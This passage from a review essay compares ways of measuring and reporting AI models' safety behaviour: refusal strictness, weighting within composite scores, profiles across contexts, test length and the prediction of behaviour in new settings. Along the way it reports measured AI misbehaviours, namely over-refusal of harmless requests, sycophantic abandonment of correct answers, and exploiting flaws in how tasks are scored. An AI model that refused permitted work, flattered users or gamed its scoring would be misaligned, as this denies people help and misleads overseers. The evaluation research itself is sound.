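Models can differ along a single axis even if each has many separate controls. Suppose models D and E refuse a request when evidence of harm reaches a threshold, and each has independent thresholds for violence, fraud and privacy, set at 1, 2 and 3 in D and at 2, 3 and 4 in E. If both models assess requests in the same way, one number describes the difference between them, because E needs one more unit of evidence than D to refuse, whatever the kind of harm. This could happen if D's developer had used more refusal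 training on all three topics. A factor analysis of many models that differed in this way would find a single strictness factor, even though each model had several controls.

Studies of activations are therefore better at explaining how one model changes than how models differ. They suggest why a new system prompt or further training often moves refusals of harmful and harmless requests in the same direction. To explain differences between models, researchers would have to measure the same internal property in dozens of models and check whether it predicts their refusals in new contexts. They could not compare the directions directly, since each model has its own set of activations.

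The comparisons so far suggest that training changes different models in different ways. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* found that chatbot training made care more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B and sanctity more distinct in Mistral 7B, but made all five moral foundations less distinct in Qwen 2.5 7B. These are changes in how clearly a model represents each foundation, and a model can represent disloyalty clearly without condemning it severely.

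## What single scores and profiles can each be used for

Even if models differ in several ways, a single score is enough for some decisions. A company that wants to exclude models with almost no safeguards needs less detail than a hospital choosing between two cautious ones. The choice between a score and a profile also depends on how much work each takes to measure and how well it predicts behaviour that nobody has tested.

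### The weights inside a combined score

Anyone who combines several results into one score has to decide how much each result counts. Suppose two hypothetical models, P and Q, are tested on harmful and harmless requests. P refuses 95 per cent of the harmful requests and answers 60 per cent of the harmless ones, while Q refuses 80 per cent and answers 90 per cent.

P leads Q by 88 to 82 if a tester averages four tests of harmful requests and one of over-refusal, but Q leads by 85 to 77.5 if the two behaviours have equal weight. P leads whenever harmful requests have more than two thirds of the weight. They have four fifths in the five-test average only because the tester had more tests of that kind.

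Averaging is only one way to combine results. Solanke (2026), in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, catalogued 195 safety benchmarks and found composite scores with equal weights, weights by field and weights based on difficulty. Some benchmarks use a lexicographic rule, which compares models on the most important measure and uses the others only to break ties. Another, NESSiE, gives credit only if a model withholds forbidden information in one task and provides permitted information in its matching task. These rules disagree about P and Q:

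| Rule | P | Q | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five tests | 88 | 82 | P |
| Equal weight for each behaviour | 77.5 | 85 | Q |
| Success on both halves of a matched pair | 57 | 72 | Q |
| Harmful requests first, harmless ones only to break ties | 95 | 80 | P |

(The third row assumes that a model's failures on the two halves are unrelated.)

A poor scoring rule can also reward a model that makes no distinctions. R-Judge, which tests whether models recognise unsafe behaviour by agents, reports an F1 score. F1 combines the share of flagged records that are unsafe with the share of unsafe records that the model flags. Wang and colleagues calculated that always answering "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results. This strategy reaches that score because it catches every unsafe record, and slightly more than half of the records are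 unsafe.

### When a single score is defensible

A single score can be used for screening, by setting a minimum that every candidate must reach. In the rankings by Khan and Hadfield-Menell, two models altered to remove refusals stayed near the unsafe end, and Gemma 2 was among the three safest under every combination of prompts and scoring method. Models in the middle moved much more, and one model trained for finance ranged over nine places. A score on these tests could therefore be used to identify the worst models, but not to choose reliably between two average ones.

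Anyone setting a floor also has to specify the test and the scoring method. On one set of prompts, the benchmark's own scorer rated 97 per cent of the models' responses unsafe. StrongREJECT's scorer rated about 45 per cent of the same responses unsafe, and JailbreakBench's about 12 per cent. If the limit were 20 per cent, the average model would pass only under JailbreakBench's scorer.

A minimum score for refusing harmful requests would still allow a model that refuses everything, so a buyer who cares about over-refusal also needs a minimum score for answering harmless ones. If the minimums were 90 per cent for refusing harmful requests and 80 per cent for answering harmless ones, P would fail the second and Q the first, but neither failure would show in an average of each model's two scores.

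A weighted score is easier to defend when the weights come from a stated policy on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose 1 per cent of the requests to a service are harmful, and its operator considers answering a harmful request K times as bad as refusing a harmless one. In 10,000 requests, P would answer 5 harmful ones and refuse 3,960 harmless ones, for a weighted error total of 5K + 3,960. Q would answer 20 and refuse 990, for a total of 20K + 990. P is the better choice if K is above 198. If 10 per cent of requests are harmful, P is better if K is above 18.

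By the same reasoning, when 1 per cent of requests are harmful, the five-test average gives one harmful answer the same weight as 396 unnecessary refusals, and the equally weighted average gives it the same weight as 99. An operator might accept either figure, but few would base the choice on how many benchmarks are available.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose a related adjustment for different kinds of harm. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Their example combines benchmark results for Claude 3 Haiku with frequencies from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column of this table applies their formula to their figures:

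| Kind of request | Refused | Share of real requests | Expected failures per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The model was weakest on violence, but it would fail far more often on sexual content because those requests are more common. The paper's table gives about 1,150 failures for violence and 120 for sexual content, but these figures do not follow from its formula. The estimates assume that real requests are as hard to refuse as the benchmark's, and that a new service would attract the same mix of users as WildChat.

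The number of failures also doesn't measure how serious each one is, so Yu and colleagues recommend multiplying likelihood by severity. Of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed, 79 per cent rely mainly on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

### What a profile costs

A profile needs a longer test than a single score, because dividing the requests among contexts makes each score less precise. A refusal rate near 50 per cent, measured on 500 requests, will typically be off by about 2.2 percentage points. If the same requests are divided equally among ten contexts, the typical error in each is about 7.1 points. Reducing the error to 2.2 points in each context would take 5,000 requests.

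More scores also create more chances to find a difference that is not there. If two models behave identically, a tester who compares them in ten contexts at the usual 5 per cent level has a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one significant difference.

Profiles are also harder to compare. If two models were equally likely to lead in each of ten unrelated contexts, one of them would lead in all ten in only about 1 in 500 comparisons. Real contexts are related, so one model leads in all of them more often than this. When neither does, the buyer has to decide how much each context matters. That suits a hospital that knows its own needs, but it burdens someone who only wants a recommendation.

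Choosing questions carefully can reduce the number needed for a profile. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a 25-item test for each of their three factors. They chose the items using three quarters of the models, then checked how well the short tests reproduced the full results for the remaining quarter. They compared these tests with random sets of 25 items and repeated the procedure with 20 different splits of the models.

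| Factor | Rank correlation, chosen items | Rank correlation, random items | Typical error, chosen items | Typical error, random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.047 | 0.062 |
| Truthfulness | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.041 | 0.048 |
| Contextual harm | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.065 | 0.067 |

Three scores per model therefore require only 75 prompts, less than 2 per cent of the full set. Choosing the items reduced the typical error most for refusal strictness and improved the ranking most for truthfulness, but it made little difference to the error or the ranking for contextual harm. Separate tests also worked better than one general test. When the researchers spread the same number of items over all eight benchmarks, the rank correlation with the full TruthfulQA results fell from 0.73 to 0.60.

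Tests that choose each question based on the model's earlier answers can be shorter still. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, estimating scores from about ten questions chosen this way gave errors 18 to 34 per cent smaller than using ten random questions. But with 50 questions, random selection was at least as accurate on five of the eight benchmarks.

A short test can at best reproduce the results of the long one, including its flaws. Models with matching scores can also differ on many individual items. Among 8,911 pairs of models, the researchers found 41 pairs so similar that a 40-item test could not separate them on any of the eight benchmarks. The models in these pairs got different results on a median of 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total. Some of these differences are due to chance, since a model does not always repeat its answers, but two models with matching scores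 on all eight benchmarks may still treat a particular request differently.

### Predicting answers to new questions

A longer description is useful only if it predicts new behaviour better. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, an Alignment Forum post by a researcher who signs as Tim, tested rankings of values in this way, using questions that Zhang, Sleight and colleagues had written to set two values against each other.

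Each value has a strength, θ, for each model. The model favours value A over value B with probability σ(θA − θB), adjusted for questions worded to favour one side. Grok 4, for example, had a strength of 3.69 for "dramatic craft" and −3.41 for "narrative restraint", so before the adjustment it should favour dramatic craft more than 99.9 per cent of the time. For GPT-4.1 mini the gap was only 1.73, which gives 85 per cent.

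Tim estimated the strengths from 90 per cent of the questions and predicted which value each model would favour in the rest, repeating this with 50 random splits. The predictions were right 88.1 per cent of the time for Grok 4 and 85.6 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 62.4 per cent for o4-mini and 62.6 per cent for o3, where guessing would give 50 per cent. A ranking of values is therefore informative for some models but of little use for others.

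In the next test, an AI auditor probed four of the models on 20 pairs of values in longer conversations. The rankings again did better than chance within each model, but they predicted differences between models for only some pairs of models. The test was favourable to the rankings, because they predicted strong preferences and clear disagreements on these pairs of values.

The rankings did not help predict refusals. Tim rewrote borderline requests to appeal to values that a model ranked highly, but the model generally refused just as often. The exception was Grok 4 on one set of questions, which could be chance. Tim suggests that training may give models firm rules about refusing that override their other priorities. If so, a profile of values and a refusal score describe different behaviour, and a buyer who cares about both kinds needs both measures. However, the handwritten part of this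 experiment had only ten questions.

### Predicting behaviour in new contexts

The rankings assume that a model's priorities are the same in every context, so their success does not show whether context-specific rankings would do better. A direct test would hold out some contexts and compare how well each model's behaviour there is predicted by its general score and by its scores in the most similar contexts. No published study appears to have done this for refusals or for priorities among values.

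Such a test would also show a limit of profiles, which is that they have no scores for contexts outside their lists. For those contexts, the user must use either the score of a similar context or the average. The case for a profile is therefore stronger the more closely a service's requests resemble the contexts already tested.

The nearest evidence comes from *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), which tested 12 model set-ups on nine evaluations, each divided into many conditions. In the sycophancy test, for example, each condition was an exam subject, and the measure was how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. The average behaviour of the other models predicted, with a correlation of 0.53, which conditions would be worst for a given model.

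If a model were stricter or more lenient than the others only by a constant amount, its results would correlate perfectly with the other models' average, apart from noise, because adding a constant does not change a correlation. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of a model's pattern that is its own as 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation with the other models' average and c is the highest correlation that noise allows. The share was about 4 per cent for a test of knowledge and 10 per cent for exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, but about 97 per cent for agents' compliance with policies. A general score would therefore lose little of a model's pattern in some fields and almost all of it in others. The estimates depend on which models are in the pool.

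A model's results in some conditions predicted its behaviour in others less well than might be expected. When a separate model used those results to forecast each model's behaviour, the forecasts had an average correlation of 0.30 with what the model actually did. They predicted behaviour better than the other models' average did on only one of the eight evaluations that allow the comparison, and on that one both correlations were close to zero. The comparison is uneven because the other models had already been tested in the exact conditions being forecast, but it suggests that a developer without results for a new context may learn more from how other models behaved there than from its own model's profile. Asking models to predict their own behaviour worked even less well, with a correlation of 0.04.

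In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of outcomes, either in answer to a plain question or while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. The broad ranking of the 50 outcomes stayed much the same across these contexts, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. A user could therefore rely on the broad ranking in a new kind of writing task, but not on the exact trade-off rates.

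The average effect of a new setting can also be misleading. *Safety Under Scaffolding* tested a program that splits a task into parts, sends them to separate copies of a model and combines the answers. The program lowered the models' safety scores by 7.3 percentage points overall. But on the questions about sycophancy, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. Part of the effect may come from the format, because the program removed the multiple-choice options from most of the parts. *Safety Under Scaffolding* concludes that developers should test each configuration they plan to use and not base release decisions on one composite score.

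### Proposals for reporting results

Several proposals would keep a summary score but require more information alongside it. Solanke found that "safety score" can mean never leaking a secret, meeting an individual user's needs or following medical ethics, depending on the benchmark. "Refusal rate" can also mean how often a model refuses harmful requests or how often it declines questions because it is unsure of the answer. Solanke proposes a standard record for each measure, stating what it counts, who or what judges the responses, and how the results are combined. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting separate scores wherever benchmarks measure different things, and justifying the weights in any total.

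Yu and colleagues also want each benchmark to list the risks it leaves out, which only 34 per cent of those they reviewed do. They recommend calling a pass rate an observed frequency instead of a probability, because it measures performance on the test's prompts, not on the requests a model will receive in use.

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) goes further and reports different kinds of evidence about values separately. Each model rates possible responses to a situation one at a time, chooses between pairs of them, and writes its own answer. In one case, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but a different response won all eight of its paired comparisons. The model's own answer was mainly about legal options and safety. An average of the three would have hidden these differences.

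The scheme allows a link between two kinds of evidence to be reported only if it meets conditions set in advance. At least 80 per cent of the responses must be usable in each of four collections of situations, and the link must have the same direction in at least three of them. It must also keep that direction when any one collection is left out. Missing answers count as missing rather than neutral.

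Of 35 model configurations, 17 gave enough usable data to test whether ratings predicted choices, and ten met all the conditions. Across the 17, a typical model chose the response it had rated higher about 73 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. No model met the conditions for claiming that its ratings and free answers expressed the same values, partly because the main scoring method detected values in only 53 per cent of the free answers. The scheme also requires many requests, 27,944 for each configuration.

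A more radical proposal replaces the score with a curve. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, compare a model's tendencies to the fragility of glass. Engineers measure fragility by finding how much force breaks the glass, and an average over a few accidental knocks would be a poor substitute. To measure a tendency in a model, they recommend four steps:

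1. Define what is under test, such as the model alone or the model with its filters.
2. State which features of a situation should affect the behaviour, such as whether the user seems malicious or whether someone is monitoring the exchange.
3. Measure those features independently of how any model responds.
4. Vary them systematically and record how the probability of the behaviour changes.

For refusals, this would give each model a curve showing how often it refuses as, for example, the user's intentions look worse. If one model's curve stayed above another's for every feature tested, a strictness axis would describe the difference between them. If the curves crossed, they would show in which situations each model is stricter. However, researchers do not yet know which features matter most.

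Voudouris and colleagues also criticise item response models that estimate question difficulty only from other AI models' answers. An AI model's latent score can then change when the pool of models changes, even if its behaviour stays the same. This criticism applies to the safety study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, of which Voudouris was a senior author.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, avoid this dependence by having a language model rate each question against a written guide. They also drop the assumption that a higher score is always better. Each question has a lower limit, l, and an upper limit, u, and a model is likely to succeed if its tendency, θ, lies between them:

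P(success) = Aσ(a(θ − l))σ(a(u − θ))

Here A and a are set so that success is certain in the middle of the range. For a question with limits of −1 and 1 and the standard slope, the probability of success is about 0.57 at either limit and 0.07 at −2 or 2. If the scale measured caution, a clearly harmful request would have only a lower limit, because no amount of caution is too much. A harmless request would have only an upper limit, and a doubtful one could have both. One scale could then cover harmful and harmless requests without reversing any scores, though using it would still mean assuming that a model is equally cautious in every context.

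The researchers tested four other tendencies, including risk aversion and answering beyond one's knowledge. To predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, they used ratings of the abilities the question requires, then tested whether adding ratings of what it demands in three of these tendencies improved the predictions. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the added ratings raised accuracy by 0.019 on benchmarks the predictor had not seen. The gain on familiar benchmarks was only 0.0015, which could be chance. The improvement is small, but it appears on new benchmarks, where a useful description should help.

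Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, have since extended the method to 28 tendencies, including Schwartz's ten values, with about 8,400 questions. They have not yet published any model's scores. A language model rated the questions without seeing their intended ranges. It matched both limits of the range exactly for 30.5 per cent of the questions and came within one level on both for 83.2 per cent. None of the 28 tendencies is a readiness to refuse or condemn, so the battery would need more scales to test a strictness axis.
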